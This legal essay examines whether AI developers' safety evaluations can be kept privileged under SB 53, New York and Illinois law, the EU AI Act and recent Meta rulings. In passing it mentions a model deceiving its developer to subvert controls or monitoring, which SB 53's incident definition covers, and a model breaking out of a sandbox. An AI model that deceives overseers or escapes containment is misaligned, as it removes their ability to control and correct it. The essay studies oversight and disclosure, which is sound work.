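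SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" but does not prescribe any particular test, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews those assessments before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include expert-level help with a biological weapon.

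With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of these assessments and their results and describe the role of any outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. If the developer in the example is large enough, it would have to publish something about its biological-weapons test, but the law does not specify whether a summary must include the 62% figure.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

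The definition of an incident is narrow. Most of it requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Unless the Hugging Face attack injured someone or caused an enormous loss, OpenAI would have had to report it only if its models had deceived the company in this way. Lawyers could dispute whether a cybersecurity test was designed to elicit deception.

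*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. A company violates the law if it breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation.

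### New York, Illinois and proposed changes

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and the governor signed amendments in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $3 million for a repeated violation. The office may also make rules that require developers to provide more information, including after an incident.

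Illinois goes further by requiring audits. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and be audited start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer must then publish the audit report, with redactions.

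California is also moving towards outside checks. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and require a registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In November, the state recommended mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, along with wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not law, but if they were enacted, a developer would find it much harder to claim that even a mid-training test was done only for its lawyers.

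Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see test records long before any lawyer did.

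### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the results of their evaluations, and give it on request to the European Commission's AI Office. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, conduct and document red-teaming, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

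These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply for those models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time they release the model. They also agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

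Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act's implementation. The Commission's original proposal for a delay mainly concerned "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than general-purpose models.

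| Record | Who receives it | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York; Illinois from 2028) | The public | Developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
| Summary of risk assessments and results for a new model (same states) | The public | Same redactions |
| Summary of risks from internal use (same states) | State emergency agency; in New York, the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public-records requests |
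| Incident report (same states) | Same agencies, and the attorney general in Illinois | Exempt from public-records requests, but agencies may share it with other government bodies |
| Annual audit report (Illinois from 2028) | The public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | Same redactions; developer keeps the full version |
| Technical documentation, including evaluation results (EU AI Act) | AI Office, on request | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
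| Report on a new model's risks (EU code of practice) | AI Office | Same protection; developer publishes a summary where necessary |

### Records a developer would have to make anyway

SB 53 makes it easier for a plaintiff to defeat a work-product claim under the "because of" test. Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to run a biological-weapons test before every release, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it skips the test. The developer could hardly persuade a judge that it ran the test because it expected a lawsuit. The plaintiff could point to the framework on the developer's website and would not need internal emails about the reason for the test.

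These laws affect attorney-client privilege less directly, since KBR's investigation was privileged even though federal rules required it. But SB 53 links a developer's tests to a business decision by requiring the framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model.

Records written for a government agency are even harder to protect. The quarterly summary for California's Office of Emergency Services resembles the materials prepared for the IRS in *Richey*, which were not privileged.

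Work that goes beyond what these laws require, as the consultant's report on Bard's filters did, is easier to protect. SB 53, for example, doesn't specifically require a developer's lawyers to replay 40 of an attacker's conversations to assess the company's liability. But if New York's new office started to require detailed analysis after incidents, developers' lawyers would have trouble claiming that they had commissioned similar analysis only because of a lawsuit.

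### What a published summary reveals

Suppose the developer's system card states that the model exceeded the company's limit for biological-weapons ability, so the company added a filter. Anyone can now learn the result without suing. A plaintiff would still want the transcripts, the 62% report and the engineers' messages, and could probably get them. A law that requires the company to publish only a summary does not limit discovery.

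The parties would be more likely to dispute the lawyers' part in writing the summary. Perhaps the first draft gave the 62% figure and the general counsel suggested "exceeded our limit" instead. The developer would have a strong claim to privilege over the general counsel's email about whether this wording could mislead the public. The plaintiff could compare the system card with the original score and ask the head of safety about the difference, but might never see the email.

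A lawyer-run test raises a harder problem. In the two-track example, the lawyers found that a filter failed on seven of 60 requests for help with a weapon. If that test counted as an assessment under a large developer's framework, SB 53 would require the developer to publish a summary of the results. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it does not mention privilege. A developer might argue that it must redact privileged material to comply with other laws, but privilege usually allows a company to withhold information without requiring it to do so.

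The developer could instead say, perhaps correctly, that the lawyers' test was about consumer protection and not part of the framework. But if the developer praised the filter in its system card and left out a serious weakness that its lawyers had found, it might violate SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It could avoid this by having the engineers confirm the flaw and publishing their result.

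The exemption from public-records requests stops the public from getting a state agency's copy of a report, but a plaintiff can still demand the developer's copy. The agency may also share the report with a future opponent in court. New York's office must consider sending incident reports to the state's attorney general, and Illinois developers send theirs to the attorney general directly. A developer that attached its lawyers' analysis to such a report could therefore lose work-product protection as well as attorney-client privilege.

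In California, a developer could argue that filing a required report doesn't waive privilege, because the state's privilege statute recognises a waiver only when the holder discloses a communication without coercion. That argument would do little to protect a legal memo attached to the report. An incident report under SB 53 includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer can provide this information without including its lawyers' advice, so attaching the memo would look voluntary.

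### Do legal duties turn testing into legal work?

Developers can reasonably respond that their lawyers need evaluation results to give legal advice. Before SB 53, the 50% limit in the example was only a company rule, but now a large developer that puts the limit in its framework can face a penalty for ignoring it. A lawyer may need the score to advise on whether the company can release the model and what its system card must disclose. After an incident, the lawyer may need the transcripts to decide whether the 15-day deadline applies.

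The definition of catastrophic risk is also hard for lawyers or engineers to apply alone. It excludes information from a model if the public can already find it elsewhere in a "substantially similar form." A lawyer might ask a biologist to compare 20 of the model's answers with published textbooks and explain which ones add something new. If the lawyer used the biologist's explanation only to advise on the definition, the explanation could be privileged under *Kovel*.

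But this argument supports privilege for the advice far more than for the test, because the training team and release committee would still need the test's score. Courts have rejected a similar argument from drug companies. SB 53 gives developers more reasons to seek privileged advice about their tests, but it also requires them to publish a summary of the results.

The law also gives developers a reason to disclose that advice. SB 53 and RAISE excuse a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose California's attorney general accuses a developer of playing down the 62% score. The developer's best evidence of good faith might be that its lawyers approved the wording, but relying on that approval would risk the kind of waiver that OpenAI avoided by giving up its good-faith defence.

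### Clauses that preserve privilege

Some laws let a company give a record to a government authority without losing protection. Virginia's and Colorado's consumer privacy laws require companies to assess certain risky uses of personal data, and the state attorney general can demand the assessments. Under both laws, complying with such a demand does not waive attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. Courts mostly reject such selective waiver when no statute provides for it.

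These clauses only preserve existing protection, so an engineer's routine assessment would remain unprotected. A federal court might also decline to follow a state's clause in a case under federal law, because federal privilege law would apply.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a similar clause. According to IRMI, developers would not have waived privilege or work-product protection for information in documentation they gave to the attorney general. But Colorado repealed and replaced the Act in May 2026, before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

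The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no such clause. It covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and requires developers to give documentation to the businesses that use those tools. The documentation must describe known risks and limitations. It must also safeguard information "protected from disclosure by state or federal law", which a developer could cite to justify leaving out privileged analysis. A developer that withholds information the business needs to meet its own disclosure duties must tell the business it has done so.

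A developer would be unwise to share its lawyers' analysis with businesses that use its tool. Those businesses are outsiders, so sharing the analysis would probably waive attorney-client privilege. They could also become the developer's opponents in court, because Colorado's law requires courts to divide fault between developers and users of a tool in discrimination cases. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

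Colorado's legislature included such a clause in another law it passed in the same session. That law, summarised in Colorado General Assembly's *No Waiver for Legal Privileges State Auditor Documents* (2026), protects privileges when state bodies share information with the state auditor for fraud-hotline investigations, but it does not cover AI developers.

SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law also have no clause preserving privilege. All three provide that their duties do not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", and a developer could argue that privilege is one of those rights. That argument might help the developer refuse to give an Illinois auditor a lawyer's memo. It would help much less once the developer had handed over the memo, although a confidentiality agreement with the auditor might preserve work-product protection.

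### In-house lawyers and the European Commission

A developer's communications with its in-house lawyers may have less protection in Europe than in the United States. In 2003, officials investigating suspected anti-competitive practices searched the offices of Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals company, and its British subsidiary Akcros. They copied two emails between Akcros's general manager and Akzo's in-house competition lawyer, who was a member of the Dutch bar. The companies claimed that the emails were privileged.

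In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals and Akcros Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the EU's highest court held that privilege does not cover communications with in-house lawyers. It reasoned that they depend too much on their employers to have the independence that EU privilege requires, even if they are subject to professional rules. Under an earlier ruling that the court followed, the communication must also concern the client's rights of defence, and the lawyer must be qualified in a European country covered by the rule. An American law firm without European-qualified lawyers might not meet the last requirement.

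*Akzo Nobel* concerned the Commission's competition investigations, so it does not automatically govern the AI Act, but the Commission would have a good argument for extending it. Like competition law, the Act lets the Commission demand documents and impose fines, and its provisions on those powers contain no separate privilege rule. The court's doubts about in-house lawyers' independence would be just as relevant to an email about a model's biological-weapons test as to one about competition.

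The risk may be smaller in practice. In competition cases the Commission can search a company's offices and come across lawyers' emails. For general-purpose models, the AI Act relies on requests for information and evaluations of the model, so the Commission would usually have to ask the company to hand over legal advice. The company could argue that the Commission didn't need the advice to check compliance. In 2024 the Court of Justice also gave strong protection to legal advice from outside lawyers, whatever the area of law, but that case concerned a law firm and did not overrule *Akzo Nobel*.

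If the Commission demanded an in-house lawyer's memo on the 62% score, and the developer handed it over only after objecting and losing, the developer could argue in a US court that the disclosure was forced and so did not waive privilege. A developer that volunteered the memo to show cooperation would be in much the same position as Toberoff in the Superman dispute.

### What developers tell investors

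Developers that sell shares to the public must also disclose information under US securities law. In its amended S-1 of November 2026, the document a company files before selling shares, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

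An investor who later sued over that statement would want the measurements and forecasts behind it. Anthropic would have trouble claiming they were legal advice if its researchers had produced them to apply the company's safety policy. It could much more easily protect its lawyers' advice on how to describe them in the filing.

Investors can sue if a registration statement, such as an S-1, contains a materially false statement or is misleading because it omits a fact. Statements of opinion can also create liability. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has not consulted a lawyer. An AI developer that told investors it believed its testing complied with SB 53 could face questions about how it reached that view. It could refuse to reveal its lawyers' advice, but would then have to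 defend the statement without it.

Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by proving they made a reasonable investigation. If a director relied on the company lawyers' review of its safety tests as proof, investors would have a strong argument for seeing it. The company could also waive attorney-client privilege by giving the review to the banks before the sale, because the banks are outsiders with their own reasons for wanting it.

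## Why a developer might claim privilege anyway, and what it risks

A developer that expects to lose a privilege claim over its safety evaluations may still have reasons to make one. A successful claim may keep a damaging result from the jury, and even a failed one makes the opponent spend time and money fighting it. But the developer gives up evidence that might have helped its defence, and it risks a finding that it used its lawyers to hide wrongdoing.

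### What a developer stands to gain

The largest benefit of privilege is that it can keep a jury from seeing evidence that the developer knew of a danger. In the biological-weapons example, the plaintiff may be able to use chat logs to show that the model helped the attacker. The report on the 62% score would also show that the developer knew of the danger before release, and many states allow punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded a serious risk. Without the report, the jury might think nobody could have predicted the attack. Privilege helps less if the dashboard and the engineers' messages also show the score, as they usually would.

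Late disclosure can also help the party that holds the records. In a February 2025 letter to the judge in *Kadrey, et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), authors suing Meta over its use of pirated books said the company had produced 827 documents it said it had "inadvertently sequestered" during discovery, and another 521 over the next two days. Meta had also scaled back its privilege claims on 14 documents. This is the plaintiffs' account, and an honest mistake would explain the late documents as well as a tactic would. Either way, the plaintiffs could not start reading them until after the deadline.

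A claim also takes much less work to make than to contest. The developer adds a line to its privilege log, and the opponent must decide from that line whether the claim is worth contesting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* (2025) in the same case illustrates the work involved. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson privately read a single document and ruled on Meta's redactions page by page. He upheld the redactions covering entries by four lawyers but rejected those covering entries by another employee. Hixson wrote that this employee, who had changed an item's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW" but had neither asked for legal advice nor repeated any, "was just implementing a business compliance policy".

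An AI developer's evaluation team may well track its work with similar status labels, but marking a test for legal review would not protect the test. Still, no judge will read 10,000 such entries one at a time, so some weak claims may survive because nobody checks them.

### A simple model of the decision

In purely financial terms, a claim pays if

p(D − V) + (1 − p)(d − s) > C

where:

- p is the chance that the claim succeeds
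- D is the liability the developer avoids if it succeeds
- V is the value of the helpful evidence the developer gives up
- d is the gain from delay if the claim fails, including the pressure of extra costs on the opponent
- s is the expected sanction if the claim fails
- C is the cost of running separate tests for the lawyers.

Suppose p = 0.3 and, in millions of dollars, D = 100, V = 60, d = 10, s = 5 and C = 8. Winning is worth 100 − 60 = 40 and happens 30% of the time, so it contributes 12. Losing is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and happens 70% of the time, so it contributes 3.5. The total of 15.5 is nearly twice the cost of 8, so the claim pays.

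If the developer tested carefully and its results would be its best defence, so that V = 100, winning the privilege dispute is worth nothing. The total falls to 3.5, and claiming privilege loses money. With the other numbers unchanged, claiming privilege breaks even at V = 85. V can be this high because a developer that shows the jury its lawyers' favourable results will probably have to produce the unfavourable ones too.

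Under the formula, even weak claims can be profitable. At the original value of V = 60, the claim is profitable whenever its chance of success is above about 9%. A developer that merely copies a lawyer on its ordinary tests spends almost nothing on separate testing, so even a claim with a 3% chance is worth about 6 at a cost of roughly zero. The expected sanction would have to exceed 11, more than the whole gain from delay, to make such a claim unprofitable.

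Sanctions can be tiny compared with the liability at stake. In 2023 a federal judge ordered Facebook and its law firm to pay about $925,000 for their conduct during discovery in a privacy case that Facebook settled for $725 million. Among other things, they had insisted on withholding employees' emails about an internal investigation after a magistrate judge refused to treat the whole investigation as privileged.

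The model has important gaps. D and V both depend on the test result, which nobody knows when the lawyers commission the test. A bad result makes D large and V small, and a good result does the opposite. The developer can also wait for the result and then waive privilege over a good one. V is therefore partly a loss it can avoid, if it decides early enough and has no bad results on the same subject.

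The formula also omits the cost of what the engineers fail to learn. If keeping a flaw from them added $10 million to the expected cost of future accidents, the first claim would no longer pay, because 15.5 is less than 18. Some of that cost would fall on people harmed in the accidents, and a company looking only at its own finances might ignore that part.

Finally, s could be far larger than 5. If a judge found that the developer had used its lawyers to conceal evidence, she might let the jury hear about it, and the jury might then stop believing the developer's witnesses. With s = 40, the total in the first example is −9 even before subtracting the cost of the tests.

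### The crime-fraud exception

Attorney-client privilege does not cover a client's use of a lawyer to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. This exception depends on the client's purpose, so it can apply even if the lawyer suspects nothing. A client keeps the privilege if they ask whether a plan is legal, learn that it is not, and drop it.

Hixson took his two-part test for the crime-fraud exception from the Ninth Circuit. First, the party opposing privilege must show that the client was committing or planning a crime or fraud when it sought the lawyer's advice, and wanted the advice to further that scheme. Second, the communications must be sufficiently related to the scheme and made to further it. In the District of Columbia, the opposing party needs only probable cause to believe that the client consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and misused the lawyer's services. The Ninth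 Circuit sets a higher standard in civil cases, where the opposing party must show that the exception more likely than not applies.

An opponent who has not seen the messages will struggle to prove any of this, so the usual first step is to ask the judge to read them. The opponent needs much less evidence for that request than to prove the exception. In the authors' case against Meta, Chhabria (2025) ordered the company to submit the disputed documents with the supposedly privileged parts marked.

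The authors' argument eventually failed because of timing. They alleged that Meta had distributed more than 40 terabytes of pirated material while downloading books from Anna's Archive, an online collection of pirated works. But Meta created the disputed document on 27 June 2024, after the downloading ended. Hixson held that a communication cannot further a crime that is already over. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta again averts loss of attorney-client privilege on Kadrey's asserted crime-fraud* (2025) mentions a similar attempt against Anthropic. The authors suing OpenAI also failed to establish the crime-fraud exception.

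The timing rule should protect most honest reviews after an AI incident. If the developer's lawyers investigate whether releasing the model was negligent, their advice comes too late to further the release. The advice could still further a later fraud, such as a false incident report to the state.

Before release, a plaintiff invoking the crime-fraud exception would have to identify the crime or fraud that the legal advice was meant to further. Running a dangerous-capability evaluation is not a crime, and neither is getting a bad score. A system card that deliberately misled customers about the score might be a fraud. The exception could then reach emails in which a lawyer helped write the card, but not emails from a lawyer who had warned the company to correct it.

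### Four documents about teenagers

Judges who read the same four Meta documents have disagreed about how broadly the exception applies. Their dispute is the closest available comparison to AI safety tests because it concerned lawyers' advice to employees who were studying the harm a product might do.

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. During discovery, Meta handed over four sets of messages in which its researchers discussed what lawyers had told them about research into teenagers. The District pointed out that the messages might be privileged, and Meta demanded them back. The messages dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing a large group of federal lawsuits over its effects on teenagers.

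Judge Yvonne Williams read the messages privately. On 23 October 2025, in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, she described them as follows:

- In two of the documents, researchers relayed advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators might use it.
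- A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.
- The fourth recounted legal advice about a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

Williams first rejected two of the District's other arguments. Meta had not lost the privilege by describing the documents poorly in its privilege log. It also had not lost the privilege when a senior executive publicly denied that Meta buries research it dislikes, because he had not revealed any legal advice or spoken to gain an advantage in court.

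But she held that the crime-fraud exception applied, which in the District also covers misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams found probable cause that Meta had "sought and heeded the advice of its counsel to obfuscate its potential liability" in the federal lawsuits. She did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct. The company called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said nobody had deleted any research findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

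In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in redescribing the messages, according to *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026). Her second reason was that the messages, if true, were "direct evidence that Meta engaged in a consumer fraud", according to a passage quoted in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, 2026), which was filed in support of Meta.

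A week later, on 12 January, the federal court handling the other lawsuits in California reached the opposite conclusion. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang accepted that advice to destroy evidence or irreversibly alter it could fall within the exception. But the first two documents discussed a possible change to a study proposal that the researchers "ultimately" did not make. The third was about redesigning the study, and its redacted messages did not mention changing evidence. Staff had changed the slides discussed in the fourth, but Meta still had the earlier versions. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his reasoning at length.

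Kang therefore upheld the privilege and ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions of the research documents, so the plaintiffs could see what had changed. He allowed the plaintiffs to challenge the privilege again if those versions did not exist.

Three days later, a state judge in Los Angeles also ruled for Meta. Under the ruling, a lawyer can advise a company confidentially on what to research next, how to describe the research and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The plaintiffs could criticise the research and Meta's failure to publish it, but could not see the legal advice behind those decisions.

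Meta then asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that would have made Williams withdraw her ruling. The court refused on 16 July 2026. It would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The judges therefore did not have to say whether they agreed with Williams. Meta had demanded the first document back 16 months earlier, which suggests how much delay even a losing claim can cause.

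### Why the judges disagreed

The main disagreement was over what counts as misconduct. The California judges required the plaintiffs to identify evidence that had been destroyed or hidden. Williams thought it was enough that lawyers had told researchers, while lawsuits were pending, to change their work to obscure Meta's liability.

The judges also considered different evidence. Kang asked Meta follow-up questions and accepted sworn statements that its lawyers had never told the researchers to delete or alter data, results or conclusions. Williams relied on the messages and declined to consider Meta's later evidence. Kang added that his different result was unsurprising because he was applying a different legal standard.

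In their brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice object that Williams's reasoning could cover almost any advice about legal risk. Lawyers routinely tell employees not to write "this is negligence" in an email when they are only guessing, and that advice makes a later case harder to prove. They also argue that evidence of consumer fraud is different from advice that furthers it. Both objections are persuasive. If a message lost its privilege whenever it helped to prove the plaintiff's case, the privilege would do little for anyone accused of fraud.

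But the brief makes the advice sound more ordinary than Williams's description does. Correcting a careless phrase is different from removing a finding because an investigator might use it. A lawyer who removes such findings may leave the company's own managers less informed.

The California approach does little about that problem. It lets plaintiffs eventually compare the drafts, but executives may have to decide based on the edited version in the meantime. At a trial of several states' claims in August 2026, the states revealed that in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before the head of Instagram saw it, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". He testified that "this is all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. An AI developer's release committee could be in the same position if lawyers took the 62% score out of its slides.

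Meta's privilege disputes continued after its success before Kang. In May he again refused to apply the exception, this time rejecting a request from state attorneys general, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). Law360's *Meta Atty 'Absolutely Wrong' On Client Privilege, Judge Warns* reports that during the August trial, the trial judge told one of Meta's in-house lawyers they were "absolutely wrong" about the standard for privilege. The states then asked the trial judge to make Meta review all its privilege claims again.

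She raised the subject again when she approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. In September a federal judge ordered Meta to re-examine its privilege claims over 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The settlement shouldn't be attributed to these disputes, but a company that has annoyed a judge with weak privilege claims can expect her to examine even its good ones more closely.

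### Advice about a test and instructions to change it

An AI developer's lawyers have to discuss test results with engineers, so they cannot avoid this problem by staying out of research. But they can distinguish explaining a result's legal meaning from telling the engineers to change the result. The table assumes that someone has already sued the developer over its models and that each message would otherwise be privileged.

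| What the lawyer tells the evaluation team | Likely result under the California rulings | Likely result under Williams's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| "The score may make our system card misleading. Correct the card or delay the release." | Privileged | Privileged |
| "Don't run the follow-up test. A plaintiff could use it." | Privileged | Could lose the privilege |
| "Your draft calls the model a weapon. Say what you measured." | Privileged, but the developer produces the earlier draft | Probably privileged, if the aim is accuracy |
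| "Take the 62% out of the committee's slides. It looks bad in a lawsuit." | Privileged, if the developer keeps and produces the earlier slides | Could well lose the privilege |
| "Delete the transcripts before the plaintiff asks for them." | Not privileged | Not privileged |

The instruction not to run a follow-up test is probably the most worrying for safety. Under the Los Angeles ruling, a company can take confidential advice about its future research, and a test that was never run has no earlier version to produce. The plaintiff could show that the developer stopped testing after a bad score, but might never learn that a lawyer had recommended it. Other laws limit this tactic. For example, skipping the follow-up test could violate California's SB 53 if the developer promised it in its published framework.

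Version history is a developer's best protection for the messages about drafts and slides. Kang could uphold Meta's privilege because the old files still existed. Evaluation reports are often shared documents that several people edit at once, so once a developer expects a lawsuit, it should make sure its software keeps every version. The developer would also be wise to let its engineers decide how to describe their own results.

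### How privilege changed cybersecurity reports

Schwarcz and colleagues' interviews about data breaches suggest that privilege can do damage even when nobody tells an engineer to hide anything. Lawyers often lead breach investigations to try to keep the findings out of court, and the study found that this affected the investigations in several ways.

Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements in writing, since a list of fixes reads like an admission that the old defences were inadequate and makes the report look like business advice. When there was a final report, lawyers restricted who could read it inside the company, sometimes excluding the technical staff who would have to prevent the next breach. They also limited investigators' direct contact with those staff. Some preferred to hire a firm that did not know the client's network, so that its work would look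 different from routine security work.

A lawyer who has read rulings like the one against Capital One would reasonably circulate the next report to fewer people and hire a different firm. Each step strengthens the privilege claim but makes the investigation less useful.

Insurers suffered too, because they often could not get the reports. An insurer that sees hundreds of breaches could in principle work out which defences prevent them, but not if each client's lawyers keep the causes confidential.

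The study relies on what people chose to tell the interviewers, and investigators who dislike working under lawyers may exaggerate the harm. It also did not measure whether companies that kept their investigations privileged had more breaches afterwards. But the lawyers described much of this behaviour themselves and had no obvious reason to invent it.

The findings apply best to AI incidents. After a model breaks out of a sandbox, a developer faces much the same pressures as a company that has lost its customers' data, and may hire the same law firms and security experts. If OpenAI had kept its whole account of the Hugging Face attack within its legal team, other developers would have had less information to use when checking their own test environments.

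They carry over less well to testing before release. A breach investigation is usually a one-off job for outsiders, so lawyers can take it over without stopping the company's normal work. If lawyers cut an AI developer's evaluators off from the training team, the developer would quickly notice that it could no longer tell whether its changes to the model were working. SB 53 and the developers' own policies also require some written results.

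A milder version of the problem seems more likely for this routine testing. Evaluators who worry about lawsuits might report a score without saying what they think it means, or raise doubts in a call instead of a message. *Dowling*, the cruise-ship case, gives some reason to doubt that companies would stop reviewing safety for fear of lawsuits, but employees could still write less candid minutes of safety meetings.

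### What AI developers have done so far

AI companies have been willing to claim privilege broadly, including over technical records they can connect to a lawyer. OpenAI claimed it over its spreadsheet and Slack channel, Workday over its bias tests, and Meta over its compliance record.

But the disputes were about copyright and hiring, where companies can already tell from existing law what they might be liable for. The disputes are weak evidence that developers use privilege to hide dangerous-capability evaluations. Much of the public evidence suggests that developers are open about those evaluations. Developers publish system cards, some also publish risk reports, and OpenAI released an independent report on the Hugging Face attack.

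Publication is limited as evidence because the law now requires large developers to publish some of this material, and a company that writes its own summary can leave out what embarrasses it. For METR's November 2026 assessment of how quickly Anthropic's AI research was accelerating, Anthropic let METR see internal data and publish its conclusions, including that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

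Anthropic said it redacted the evidence because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is about competition and safety rather than legal advice, and it would matter less in a lawsuit, where the plaintiff could still get the evidence under a protective order. Redactions in a public report are therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would claim privilege in court.

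The same caution applies to the redacted documents that OpenAI gave California's investigators. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to withhold the ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and ordered their release with most redactions removed. The ruling concerned a user's conversations, not records of OpenAI's tests.

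Developers may also be running tests through their lawyers already, without the public knowing. People would normally learn of a privileged test only if someone sued and the developer had to list it among the records it was withholding. If California demands OpenAI's evaluation records, the company's description of what it is withholding should be better evidence of this practice than anything now public.
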